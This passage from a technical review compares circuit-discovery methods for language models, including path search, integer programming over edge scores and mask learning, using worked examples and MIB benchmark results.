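Brunello and colleagues searched backward because scoring an unfinished path in a forward search takes a lot of computation. A path that starts at the input and stops halfway can reach the logits by every remaining route, so measuring its effect exactly requires a full run of the rest of the model. They tried estimating this effect with gradients, but the estimates were poor in the early layers, where a forward search makes its first decisions.

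The backward search assumes that a completed path contributes no more than its partial path did. Brunello and colleagues support this by observing that longer paths tend to have less influence, but they don't prove it. The assumption can fail when effects cancel. Suppose two routes lead into the same head, and one raises the right answer's logit by 3 while the other lowers it by 2.8. If their effects add, replacing the head's whole output changes the logit by only 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the search stops there and never tests the route that raises the logit by 3. This is a milder form of the problem with A and B, since the partial solution's score again doesn't show how much it could improve when extended.

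#### Results and cost

On IOI in GPT-2 small, IPE recovered 97.5% of the nodes in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand, but only 47.6% of its edges. Brunello and colleagues attribute the difference to the much larger number of possible edges. Extra components don't lower either score, so a search that returned the whole model would score 100% on both.

The MIB benchmark evaluates circuits made of edges, so Brunello and colleagues gave each edge the sum of the scores of all the paths through it. Their CPR results on the benchmark's IOI task were very different for its two smallest models:

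| Version of IPE | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Removing paths | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Replacing paths with counterfactual values | 2.24 | 0.35 |

The score of 2.24 was among the best on the benchmark for that model and task, while 0.35 was barely above the 0.28 that random scores get. Counterfactual values probably helped on GPT-2 small because the benchmark patches with them. Brunello and colleagues suspect that the search found too few edges on Qwen-2.5. That model has more layers, so it has far more candidate paths, and many paths reuse edges that the search has already found.

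Lowering the threshold would find more edges, but the computation required grows exponentially as the threshold falls. The search must also include more paths, on average, for each edge in the circuit. Scoring every edge would require a threshold too low to be practical. Brunello and colleagues consider their current implementation unsuitable for much larger models.

### Two other ways to extract paths

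Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, also use a threshold but don't patch anything. They fix the attention patterns and MLP activations at their values on one prompt and divide the answer's logit among the components that produced it. They then divide each component's share among the earlier components that fed it, and continue until they reach the input. When they list individual paths, they drop any share smaller than 0.001.

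On 100 IOI prompts, this method recovered three types of connection from the known circuit, including whether each one ran through a head's query, key or value. The expected type of head appeared in at least 95% of the traces. However, components in the first layer received large shares even on prompts without the task, so a large share doesn't show that a component is causally important. Like IPE's threshold, this one can also miss paths, because shares can be negative and a small share could split into a large positive one and a large negative one. The method limits how much shares can grow in this way but doesn't rule it out.

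In *Skill Path*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) prune before looking for paths. They split each layer of GPT-2 small into parts whose outputs add up exactly to the layer's output, and run ACDC on many small groups of prompts. To isolate a skill, such as repeating an earlier pattern, they then keep the paths that often appear in circuits for the original prompts but not in circuits for altered prompts that lack the skill.

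Removing these paths, between 325 and 622 per skill, stopped the model from giving its original answer on almost every prompt. Removing 500 random paths had much less effect. The skill paths are therefore necessary for the answer, but they aren't enough to reproduce it, because the method by design excludes everything else the model does with the prompt. The method also inherits ACDC's mistakes, since wrongly deleting one edge removes every path through it before the comparison begins.

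### Exact search with an upper bound

Liu and colleagues' algorithm evaluates a partial path by how large the contribution of any completed version could be, rather than by its current score. It returns exactly the *k* paths with the largest contributions.

They define a path's contribution by averaging gradients between a baseline input *x*′, such as a black image, and the actual input *x*. For a path *p* that starts at input *i*,

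$$C_p = \sum_t w_t\,(x_i - x'_i) \prod_{l=1}^{L} J_l(t),$$

where *t* runs over points on the line between the two inputs, *w_t* is the weight of each point, and *J_l*(*t*) is the derivative of the path's neuron in layer *l* with respect to its neuron in the layer before. Apart from a small error from using a limited number of points, the contributions of all the paths add up to the difference in output between the two inputs.

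With one input and one point, the contribution is a single product. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the strongest path becomes the longest path in a graph whose edge lengths are the logarithms of the absolute derivatives. The sums are ln 0.6 + ln 0.3 = −1.71 for X and ln 0.5 + ln 0.9 = −0.80 for Y, so Y is the stronger path. Standard algorithms can list the *k* longest paths in such a graph efficiently. With several points, the contribution is a sum of products, whose logarithm doesn't split into one term per edge, and the problem with P and Q returns.

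Liu and colleagues handle this case with best-first branch and bound. Let *v_t* be the product for a partial path at point *t*, including the weight and the change in the input. Let *R*(*t*) be the largest absolute product that any continuation could have at that point. Then every completed version of the path satisfies

$$|C_p| \le \sum_t |v_t|\,R(t).$$

A single pass backward from the output computes *R*(*t*) for every neuron and point. The search then runs forward from the input:

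1. Put the empty path in a queue ordered by upper bound.
2. Take out the entry with the largest value.
3. If it is a partial path, extend it to every neuron in the next layer and put the results back in the queue. Use upper bounds for partial paths and exact contributions for complete ones.
4. If it is a complete path, return it as the next strongest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until *k* paths have come out.

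When a complete path reaches the front of the queue, its exact contribution is at least as large as every remaining upper bound, so no undiscovered path can contribute more.

The same logic works on the X and Y example. Suppose we know only that no continuation can multiply a score by more than 0.9. The bounds are then 0.54 for X and 0.45 for Y, so the search extends X first and finds a score of 0.18. Y's bound is now the largest, so the search extends Y and finds 0.45, which must be the best. If X had led to 0.48, which is above Y's bound, the search could have stopped without extending Y.

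A true upper bound would also solve the problem with A and B. Adding B to A gives a value of 5, so the bound for A alone would have to be at least 5, and the search couldn't discard A in favour of C and D. Liu and colleagues can compute a useful bound because a path's contribution has a simple formula. The faithfulness of a set of components has no such formula, so a useful bound is harder to compute. A bound that is far too high would force the search to examine nearly everything.

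#### Speed and limits

The largest test used a fully connected network with 12 hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained on handwritten digits. The network has about 1.5 × 10^28 paths. The algorithm found the 100,000 strongest in 11 minutes on a laptop, although memory use peaked at 80 GB on a machine with 36 GB. In tests on smaller networks, running time grew roughly linearly with layer width and faster than linearly with depth.

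Liu and colleagues also calculated contributions in an image transformer and a model of the mouse retina, but they timed the search only on fully connected digit classifiers. They haven't applied it to a language model. In GPT-2 small, storing the derivatives between one pair of layers neuron by neuron would take 2.5 TB. Searching over whole attention heads instead would reduce the number of paths but make tight bounds harder to compute.

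The guarantee covers the ranking but not the running time. *R*(*t*) takes the best continuation at each point separately, and there may be no single path that achieves all of those values. Suppose a partial path has *v_t* = 0.5 at each of two points, and its only continuations have products of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The upper bound is 1.0, but each completed path contributes only 0.5. If many bounds are this loose, the search could need to examine an enormous number of paths.

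The guarantee also does not mean that the top paths form a small circuit. In a network with three hidden layers and about 1.6 billion paths, fewer than 0.1% of the paths accounted for half of the output, but that could still be more than a million paths. By the same measure, around 10% of the neurons in a layer, or about 13, were enough. Liu and colleagues got these figures by adding up the contributions, rather than by running the network with the other paths removed.

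#### Contribution and removal are different measures

Exact search finds the best paths only according to its own score, and IPE uses a different one. Liu and colleagues compare contributions with the effects of patching in a toy network that computes *d* = *a* + *b* − *ab*. Inputs *a* and *b* each reach *d* directly and through a neuron *c*, which computes *ab* and has a negative connection to *d*. With *a* = *b* = 1 and a baseline of zero, the output is 1:

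| Path | Contribution | Effect of removing only this path | Effect of restoring only this path |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* → *d* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *b* → *d* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *a* → *c* → *d* | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| *b* → *c* → *d* | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The two paths through *c* interact, because *c* outputs zero if either input is missing. Removing each path separately counts their joint effect twice, while restoring each separately misses it. Noising and denoising make the same errors with an AND gate. IPE's path removal gives the values in the removal column. The contribution splits the joint effect equally, so the total is correct, but no single intervention in this example has an effect of −0.5.

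In practice, a path's contribution can be close to its patching effect. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of patching each of the 100 strongest paths through one neuron in a digit classifier while varying which other paths they patched. The contributions closely followed the patching effects.

### How much a beam gains

No published experiment seems to compare greedy and beam search for language-model circuits using the same scores and a range of beam widths. Brunello and colleagues come closest. They mention two alternatives to their threshold, a best-first search that stops after a set number of paths and a beam that keeps the top *K* extensions at each depth. They report that both seemed to perform similarly in limited tests, but give no figures.

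Liu and colleagues compared beam search with exact search instead of greedy search, and only in a digit classifier with three hidden layers. Their beam search went through the layers in order and kept the most important edges or neurons in each. To recover all of the strongest paths they wanted, it had to list about 100 times that many paths when it selected edges, and about 10,000 times that many when it selected neurons.

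Those ratios may make beam search look weaker than it is, because this beam ranked edges and neurons by their individual importance. A beam that ranked partial paths by their combined score might need far fewer candidates.

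## Choosing the best edge set with integer programming

Exact search also works for whole circuits if the goal is to maximize total edge score instead of faithfulness. Standard software can find the connected set of edges with the highest total. In their entry to the 2025 shared task, a competition based on MIB, Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores but replaced backward greedy selection with an exact method. Since only the selection method changes, this is the most direct test of how far greedy selection falls short of exact selection.

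### The integer program

An integer linear program maximises a weighted sum of whole-number variables under linear constraints. Here each edge *e* has a variable *x*ₑ, which is 1 if the circuit keeps the edge and 0 if not, and each node *v* has a similar variable *y*ᵥ. Let *a*(*e*) be the edge's score, *k* the largest number of edges allowed, *s* the input and *t* the output. The program is

$$
\begin{aligned}
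\max\ & \sum_{e} a(e)\,x_e \\
\text{subject to}\ & \sum_{e} x_e \le k && \text{(edge budget)} \\
& y_s = y_t = 1 && \text{(the circuit contains input and output)} \\
& x_e \le y_u,\ \ x_e \le y_v && \text{(a kept edge } u \to v \text{ has both its nodes)} \\
& \sum_{e \text{ out of } u} x_e \ge y_u && \text{(each kept node } u \ne t \text{ has an outgoing edge)} \\
& \sum_{e \text{ into } v} x_e \ge y_v && \text{(each kept node } v \ne s \text{ has an incoming edge)}
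\end{aligned}
$$

The graph has no cycles, so following kept edges forward from any kept node must end at the output, and following them backward must end at the input. Every kept edge therefore lies on a path from input to output. Unlike backward greedy selection, the program uses none of its edge budget on dead ends.

A complete path may still not work, because a head with a single kept edge into its query satisfies the constraints even if its value input is corrupted.

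### An example with a budget of two

Suppose a network has two paths, one through node a and one through node b:

| Edge | Score |
|---|---|
| input → a | 2.0 |
| a → output | 0.3 |
| input → b | 0.4 |
| b → output | 0.5 |

Backward greedy selection starts at the output, where the only candidate edges are a → output (0.3) and b → output (0.5). It takes b → output. It then chooses input → b (0.4) over a → output (0.3) and finishes with a total score of 0.9. The 2.0 edge never becomes a candidate because a is not in the circuit.

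The integer program compares whole sets:

| Two edges | Total | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| input → a and b → output | 2.5 | No, because a leads nowhere and b receives nothing |
| input → a and a → output | 2.3 | Yes |
| input → b and b → output | 0.9 | Yes |

The integer program chooses the path through a, for a total of 2.3. With a budget of three, the greedy search adds a → output, but pruning then deletes that edge because a has no incoming edge, so the total stays at 0.9. The two methods agree only with a budget of four, because they then keep every edge.

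### Filtering unstable edges and requiring positive ones

Nikankin and colleagues made two other changes, which they tested separately and together with the integer program. The first deals with edges whose scores change sign from one sample of prompts to another. They used bootstrapping, which means drawing new datasets from the original one with replacement, and computed every edge's score on each of τ = 10 such datasets. If an edge's scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, they calculated the interval

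$$\mu \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\tau}}$$

and kept the edge only if the whole interval lay beyond a fixed threshold on the same side of zero as μ. With a threshold of zero and σ = 0.05, the interval extends 0.031 either way. An edge with a mean of 0.05 would stay and one with a mean of 0.02 would go.

This is a looser filter than the usual 95% interval. The spread of bootstrap scores already estimates the uncertainty in an edge's score, and dividing that spread by √τ narrows the interval. More resampling therefore lets through more edges with uncertain scores. In practice, changing τ to 5 or 15 had no consistent effect on CPR, although on one task CPR fell from 1.39 at τ = 5 to 1.08 at τ = 15.

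The other change is the positive-negative ratio, which reserves a minimum share of the circuit for edges with positive scores. The integer program enforces it with a constraint that the number of kept edges with *a*(*e*) > 0 must be at least the chosen share of *k*. This matters mainly when edges are selected by the magnitude of their scores, as they are for CMD. A program that maximizes the sum of signed scores already leaves out negative edges unless they are needed to complete a path.

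### What each change contributed

The tests covered six model-task pairs. GPT-2 small was tested only on IOI. Qwen-2.5 was tested on IOI and on multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects (MCQA). Gemma-2, a 2-billion-parameter Google model, was tested on both of these tasks and on school science questions (ARC-Easy). The table shows the number of pairs in which each version beat greedy selection on validation data. The CPR tests did not include the ratio.

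| Version | Better CMD | Better CPR |
|---|---|---|
| Integer program | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Bootstrapping | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Positive-negative ratio | 3 of 6 | – |
| Integer program and bootstrapping | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Integer program and ratio | 4 of 6 | – |
| Bootstrapping and ratio | 2 of 6 | – |
| All three | 2 of 6 | – |

Bootstrapping accounts for nearly all of the improvement in CPR. It raised average CPR by 0.16 on its own, while the integer program alone left it almost unchanged. The two together raised it by 0.15.

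However, bootstrapping made CMD much worse for some model-task pairs. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, CMD rose from 0.025 to 0.285, probably because the filter removes an edge from circuits of every size, so even large circuits cannot come close to the full model.

The integer program improved CMD in all three pairs with GPT-2 small or Qwen-2.5 and worsened it in all three with Gemma-2. Adding the ratio changed the result only for Gemma-2, on IOI and MCQA. The ablation of the ratio is hard to reconcile with the published constraint. Minimum shares from 0.6 to 0.9 gave exactly the same CMD as no minimum, while shares from 0.3 to 0.55 gave different results in five of the six pairs. A lower minimum is easier to satisfy, so if 0.9 leaves the best circuit unchanged, 0.3 should too. The code may have applied the constraint differently, or the solver may have returned other solutions with the same total.

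### Results on test data

Nikankin and colleagues then chose one combination for each metric and ran it on MIB's public test set. They combined the integer program with the ratio for CMD and with bootstrapping for CPR.

| Model and task | CMD, greedy | CMD, new | CPR, greedy | CPR, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.031 | 0.029 | 2.49 | 2.51 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 0.037 | 0.037 | 2.27 | 2.51 |
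| Qwen-2.5, MCQA | 0.185 | 0.182 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| Gemma-2, IOI | 0.066 | 0.076 | 5.62 | 5.45 |
| Gemma-2, MCQA | 0.088 | 0.091 | 1.88 | 1.91 |
| Gemma-2, ARC-Easy | 0.046 | 0.045 | 1.91 | 1.89 |

The new methods did better than greedy selection in all six comparisons on the two smaller models, though one difference was too small to show in the table. They did worse in four of the six on Gemma-2. Most of the differences are tiny. The average CMD over the six pairs was slightly worse than with greedy selection, because the loss on IOI in Gemma-2 was larger than all the gains combined.

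On the shared task's private test set, Arad and colleagues list a single entry for all three techniques. Its CPR was higher than that of EAP-IG in seven of nine model-task pairs. Its CMD was lower in three pairs, equal in three and higher in three. For Llama 3.1 on MCQA, its CMD was 0.45, against 0.14 for EAP-IG. The entry probably used different combinations of techniques for different tasks, because its CMD for IOI in Qwen-2.5 was 0.01, whereas all three techniques together had scored 0.27 on validation data. These results therefore don't show how much the integer program alone contributed.

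### Higher total scores, little more faithfulness

In early experiments, Nikankin and colleagues found that the integer program reached much higher total scores than greedy selection, though they give no figures, but faithfulness hardly rose. They conclude that EAP-IG scores don't match the edges' real importance closely enough for an exact optimum to help.

Exact optimisation can make errors in the scores more harmful. Among edges of similar importance, it favours those whose scores are too high by chance, and it finds more of them than a greedy search does. The ablations provide slight evidence of this. The integer program improved CMD over greedy selection in three of six pairs with the original scores and in five of six with bootstrapped scores, although most of those five gains were very small.

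A later experiment supports the diagnosis more strongly. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, improved the scores and left the selection simple. They added the curvature term from the second-order Taylor expansion to attribution patching's straight-line estimate, so that the estimated effect of changing an activation by δ becomes

$$\nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta,$$

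where *M* is the task metric and *H* its matrix of second derivatives. They also split the change into five smaller steps and recomputed both terms at each one. On the same six pairs, circuits built from these scores beat EAP-IG on both CPR and CMD in all but one. The table compares the change in CMD with the change from the integer program and ratio, each relative to its own EAP-IG baseline.

| Model and task | Better selection | Better scores |
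|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | −5% | −21% |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | −1% | −8% |
| Qwen-2.5, MCQA | −1% | −62% |
| Gemma-2, IOI | +16% | +1% |
| Gemma-2, MCQA | +3% | −35% |
| Gemma-2, ARC-Easy | −2% | −61% |

Better scores helped far more than exact selection did, although the percentages are only roughly comparable because the two baselines differ. Zhang and Wang did not feed their scores into an integer program, so it is still unknown how much those scores would improve exact selection.

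### What a sum of scores leaves out

The program's objective only adds up edge scores, with no term for how edges affect each other, so inaccurate scores can't be the whole explanation. Even when every score is correct, the exact optimum can be the wrong circuit. For example, two redundant edges both correctly score 0, so keeping either one adds nothing to the objective. This problem follows from the formulation, but Nikankin and colleagues don't test for it.

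Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, define cross-interactions *I*(*e*, *f*) for pairs of edges. They point out that EAP-IG can pick up some of this joint effect, but spreads it over the scores of single edges without recording which pairs it came from. A program could include the pairs by minimising the estimated damage from the edges it leaves out:

$$\min \sum_e a(e)(1-x_e) + \sum_{e<f} I(e,f)(1-x_e)(1-x_f).$$

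If every interaction is zero, this is the same as maximising the sum of signed scores. For the two redundant edges, *a* = 0 for each and *I* = 1, so dropping both does 1 unit of damage and the program keeps one of them. But with three interchangeable edges, removing any two does no damage, so every pair's interaction is zero and the program drops all three. To keep one, it would need a term for all three edges together.

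Measuring the interactions also takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of edges, and Zhang and Wang note that the number of curvature calculations grows with the square of the number of components. Tan and colleagues derive an estimate that takes less compute for two edges that enter the same component. If patching changes their signals by *d*₁ and *d*₂, and *Q* is the curvature of the task metric at that component's input, then *I* ≈ *d*₁ᵀ*Qd*₂ for small changes. The same *Q* can be used for every pair of edges entering that component, but the estimate doesn't cover edges that lead to different components, such as a name mover and its backup.

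Tan and colleagues use this result to motivate a neural network that predicts which edges belong to a circuit, rather than to build an objective. On 16 small transformers with known circuits, the median chance that it ranked a circuit edge above a non-circuit edge was 0.946, compared with 0.926 when the network could not pass information between edges. They caution that interactions between edges may not be the only reason for the difference.

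### Scaling and later methods

Even without interaction terms, the program scales poorly. GPT-2 small needs more than 32,000 edge variables, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. The integer program also has to run again for each budget, because the best large circuit may not contain the best small one. A ranking gives circuits of every size at once. Nikankin and colleagues restricted their experiments to three of MIB's four models for computational reasons and describe the gains in faithfulness as modest.

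Most later methods evaluate whole circuits instead of summing scores, and so no longer find an exact optimum. *MechRL* (2026) trains an agent to remove edges one at a time and rewards it for the faithfulness of the resulting circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) includes an algorithm that deletes components as long as the remaining circuit passes a faithfulness test.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, included interactions in the objective without listing them. Their method, JuntaLearner, gives each attention head a trainable weight and uses these weights to sample sets of heads. It patches all the heads in a set together, then adjusts the weights to favour the sets whose removal does the most damage. Training starts with large sets, which can expose redundant heads, then uses smaller ones, which help separate the heads that matter from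 the rest.

They tested it on five tasks in each of three models, with up to 8 billion parameters. Each score below is an average over circuit sizes, with extra weight on small circuits, and the maximum is 1. Necessity is the damage from removing the circuit.

| Method | Faithfulness | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 |
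| Exact patching of single heads | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Training on large sets first did better than training on single heads throughout, so the interactions contain useful information. But with one setting per model, JuntaLearner did only slightly better than a ranking by exact single-head effects, which contains no information about pairs. Both did much better than EAP-IG. For attention heads on these tasks, most of the gain came from replacing estimated scores with exact ones, as expected from Nikankin and colleagues' diagnosis.

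## Learning a circuit by optimising all components together

JuntaLearner is one of a family of methods that find a circuit by training. They give every component or edge a keep weight between 0 (fully patched) and 1 (fully kept), run the model with these weights applied, and use gradient descent to adjust all the keep weights together while the model's own parameters stay frozen. Researchers call this mask learning because the keep weights act as a mask over the network.

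An integer program searches for the best set of components using scores computed beforehand. Mask learning instead selects components directly from the circuit's measured behaviour, so interactions between components can influence which ones stay.

### Keep weights and the training objective

Let *z*ᵤᵥ be the keep weight of the edge from node *u* to node *v*. Let *y*ᵤ be the output of *u* in the masked run and *y*ᵤ′ its output on the corrupted prompt. Node *v* then receives

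$$\sum_u \left[\, z_{uv}\,y_u + (1 - z_{uv})\,y'_u \,\right].$$

An edge with a weight of 0.7 passes on 70% of the current value and 30% of the corrupted one. Training looks for the weights that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[D(G\,\|\,C_z)\right] + \lambda \sum_{u,v} z_{uv},$$

where *G* is the full model's output, *C_z* is the output with the mask in place, and *D* measures the distance between them, usually by KL divergence. The second term charges a price λ for each edge. Without it, the best solution would be to keep everything.

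Each gradient is computed with all the other edges at their current weights, so an edge's measured effect changes as the circuit around it changes. Training can also restore an edge whose weight fell earlier, which ACDC and backward selection cannot do.

### Global in scope, but no guarantee

The earlier example with four components shows how joint training can help. C and D are worth 1 each, while A and B are worth nothing alone and 5 together. Suppose that a partly kept circuit with keep weights *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* is worth 5*ab* + *c* + *d*, and that the total is this worth minus a penalty of 1.5 per unit of weight. Raising *a* then changes the total at a rate of 5*b* − 1.5, and raising *c* changes it at a rate of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

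If all four weights start at 0.5, the rate is +1.0 for A and B and −0.5 for C and D. Training raises A and B to 1 and lowers C and D to 0. Because A and B are each half present when the other's rate is measured, training finds this pair, which greedy addition misses.

If the weights start at 0.2 instead, the rate for A and B is 5 × 0.2 − 1.5 = −0.5. All four weights fall to 0, leaving an empty circuit with a value of 0, although keeping A and B would give a value of 5 − 3 = 2. No small change to the weights improves on the empty circuit, so gradient descent stays there.

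Mask learning is a global search in the sense that it optimises all the choices together and evaluates whole circuits. But gradient descent only compares a mask with slightly different ones, so it can stop at a mask that is better than similar masks but worse than a very different one.

Training may also settle on partial weights such as 0.5, but a circuit must either include or exclude each edge. Rounding many of these weights at once can change the circuit's behaviour, so most methods add randomness during training that pushes the weights toward 0 and 1.

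### Edge Pruning

Researchers first learned masks over neurons and attention heads. Conmy and colleagues found that one such method did worse than ACDC. In 2024, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues learned masks over edges instead (*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*).

Edge Pruning draws each keep weight at random from a distribution with one trainable parameter. It samples a number between 0 and 1, rescales it to the range −0.1 to 1.1, and then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. For example, a sample of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and then 0. Many keep weights are therefore exactly 0 or 1, but gradients can still reach the parameter through the weights that fall in between.

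The penalty for keeping an edge also changes during training. Bhaskar and colleagues gradually raise the target share of edges to remove, and the penalty increases while the circuit is still too large. With edge weights alone, training often failed to reach small circuits. They fixed this by adding a keep weight for each node, which can switch off all of the node's outgoing edges together. After training, they keep the edges whose weights exceed a threshold such as 0.5.

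On an IOI dataset with 30 sentence templates, all three methods below removed about 96.6% of GPT-2 small's edges after seeing 200 examples:

| Method | KL divergence from the full model |
|---|---|
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 |
| ACDC | 0.92 |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 |

Edge Pruning also matched the faithfulness of an ACDC circuit with 2.65 times as many edges. ACDC measures effects directly instead of estimating them from gradients, so inaccurate gradients can't explain why it needed more edges. On two simpler tasks, IOI with a single template and choosing between "he" and "she", Edge Pruning's advantage was slight and appeared only in the smallest circuits. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that local tests are good enough for tasks this simple.

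They then applied the method to CodeLlama-13B on the task of evaluating expressions such as "(not False) and True". The model has about 3.9 million edges, which ACDC would have to test one after another. When the prompt contained only instructions, a circuit of 1,041 edges reached 79% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. When the prompt contained worked examples, a circuit of 1,464 edges reached 87%, compared with 89% for the full model. The two circuits share 653 edges, and those alone reached 73% with instructions and 68% with examples. The model therefore seems to use much of the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt.

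### Uniform gradient sampling

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed another way to sample keep weights, also in 2024. Their method, uniform gradient sampling, stores for each edge an estimated probability θ that it belongs to the best circuit. For every training example, it draws the edge's keep weight as follows, with *w* = θ(1 − θ):

| Keep weight | Probability | If θ = 0.5 | If θ = 0.9 |
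|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | θ − *w*/2 | 37.5% | 85.5% |
| 0 | 1 − θ − *w*/2 | 37.5% | 5.5% |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | *w* | 25% | 9% |

The average weight is always θ. An edge's gradient comes only from the examples in which its weight is partial. In the rest, the edge is either present or absent, so training adjusts the other edges in circuits that resemble real ones. As θ approaches 0 or 1, partial weights become rare. Sampling also tests each edge in many different circuits, which makes it harder for the edge to get stuck at an intermediate weight.

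Li and Janson combined this with a new way to remove components, which replaces a component's output with the constant that lets the rest of the model perform best. ACDC and attribution patching can't optimise circuits this way, because the best constants depend on the circuit, so they would need retraining for every candidate. A method that already trains by gradient descent can learn the constants along with the mask. Li and Janson report that their constants led to smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier ways of removing components.

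### Redundant parts and the choice of objective

Joint optimisation doesn't by itself recover redundant components. Edge Pruning kept only one input of Chen and colleagues' OR gate because the smallest faithful circuit leaves the other out. Recovering both inputs requires a different objective rather than a better search.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, added such a term. Their method, DiscoGP, learns masks over edges and over the model's individual parameters. It optimises the masks so that the circuit is small and gives the model's answer, and so that the model without the circuit assigns equal probability to all the possible answers.

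Suppose A and B can each do a task alone. Each component kept costs 0.1, a circuit that fails costs 1, and a remainder that still succeeds costs another 1:

| Kept | Size | Circuit fails | Remainder succeeds | Total without the last term | Total with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| A only | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| A and B | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The best circuit contains only one of the two components without the last term, but both with it. Yu and colleagues report that their circuits performed almost perfectly in isolation and that the model's performance fell to roughly chance once they removed the circuit. They set removed parts to zero instead of patching them, so their results aren't directly comparable with Edge Pruning's. Their condition is also weaker than completeness as Wang and colleagues defined it, because it considers only removing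 the whole circuit.

### Matryoshka Attribution

Edge Pruning trains a mask for one target size, so a circuit of another size needs another run. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train a single ranking that is meant to work at every size. They named the method after Russian nesting dolls because each circuit contains all the smaller ones. It works as follows:

1. Give each of the *N* components a score *s*ᵢ of 0.
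2. Draw a budget *k* at random between 1 and *N* − 1, and pick a clean prompt and its corrupted partner.
3. Convert the scores into keep weights that add up to *k*.
4. Run the model with each component partly patched according to its weight.
5. Adjust all the scores to raise the logit difference, then return to step 2.

The keep weights in step 3 are

$$z_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \text{with } c_k \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i z_i = k,$$

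where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The same shift *c_k* applies to every component. With three components whose scores are 2, 0 and −2, the weights are:

| Budget | Shift | Score 2 | Score 0 | Score −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | −1.11 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| *k* = 2 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

The components' weights must add up to a budget *k*, so at a fixed budget, one component can gain weight only if others lose it. A larger budget raises every weight without changing their order. The budget also replaces the size penalty, which is hard to tune in other mask-learning methods.

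The edge version leads the MIB leaderboard, which uses a secret test set. Its average CPR is 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up, and it came first on every model-task pair by margins of 46% to 343%.

Using a single ranking could produce worse circuits, because the best large circuit may not contain the best small one. Arora and colleagues checked this with two older mask-learning methods that train separately for each circuit size. On average, 97% of the components in a smaller circuit also appeared in the larger ones with one method, and 90% did with the other. Learned circuits are therefore nearly nested even when the method doesn't require it. However, they may not be the best possible circuits, which could overlap less.

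#### The first step is a gradient attribution

At the start, all the scores are equal, so every keep weight is *t* = *k*/*N*. Let *g*ᵢ(*t*) be the rate at which the loss changes with component *i*'s keep weight when every weight is *t*, and let *ḡ*(*t*) be the average of these rates over all components. The gradient for the component's score is then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_i} = t(1-t)\left[g_i(t) - \bar g(t)\right].$$

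The factor *t*(1 − *t*) is the slope of the sigmoid. The average appears because raising one score lowers the shift, and with it everyone else's weight. Since *k* is random, the expected first step is proportional to

$$-\int_0^1 t(1-t)\left[g_i(t) - \bar g(t)\right]dt.$$

This is a form of integrated gradients, the technique behind EAP-IG. It averages the gradient along a line from the fully patched model to the intact one, giving the most weight to the middle. It varies the keep weights along this line, whereas EAP-IG varies the token embeddings. Subtracting the average shifts all components equally, so it doesn't change their order.

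With plain gradient descent, one average step gives an ordinary attribution ranking. From the second step on, the components have unequal weights, so each gradient measures a component's effect given the current weights of the others. Comparing the ranking after the first step with the ranking after further training isolates the effect of this context.

#### What further training adds

Arora and colleagues include a version without learning, which presumably adds up the gradients while all the keep weights stay equal. They compare the versions by CPR and by a measure they call compactness. Compactness is the share of prompts on which the circuit still prefers the right answer to the corrupted one, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale so that small circuits count more. These are the averages over the 12 model-task pairs in MIB, for circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks:

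| Version | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, 30 steps | 1.29 | 0.46 |
| Matryoshka Attribution without learning | 1.33 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, 500 steps | 2.06 | 0.48 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, 5,000 steps | 2.30 | 0.50 |

The version without learning scores almost the same as integrated gradients, as expected from the derivation. Learning raises CPR by 55% but barely changes compactness. The learned circuits produce a much larger logit difference, but small learned circuits are hardly better at preserving the right answer.

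Much of the gain in CPR comes from the choice of objective. The standard version maximises the logit difference, which raises CPR even beyond the full model's level. On a set of ten tasks, this objective gave an average CPR of 1.67, while training to match the full model's output by KL divergence gave 0.98. Both had a compactness of 0.52. Uniform gradient sampling, which also aims to match the model, has a CPR between 0.96 and 1.08 on the three pairs that Arora and colleagues list. Those scores look poor on the leaderboard but are close to what a perfect copy of the model would get. Researchers dispute whether a benchmark should reward circuits for overshooting the model.

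The edge results also depend on the measure:

| Method, edge circuits | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 1.56 | 0.93 |
| Edge Pruning, one target size | 2.53 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 6.59 | 0.83 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, more small budgets | 6.29 | 0.92 |

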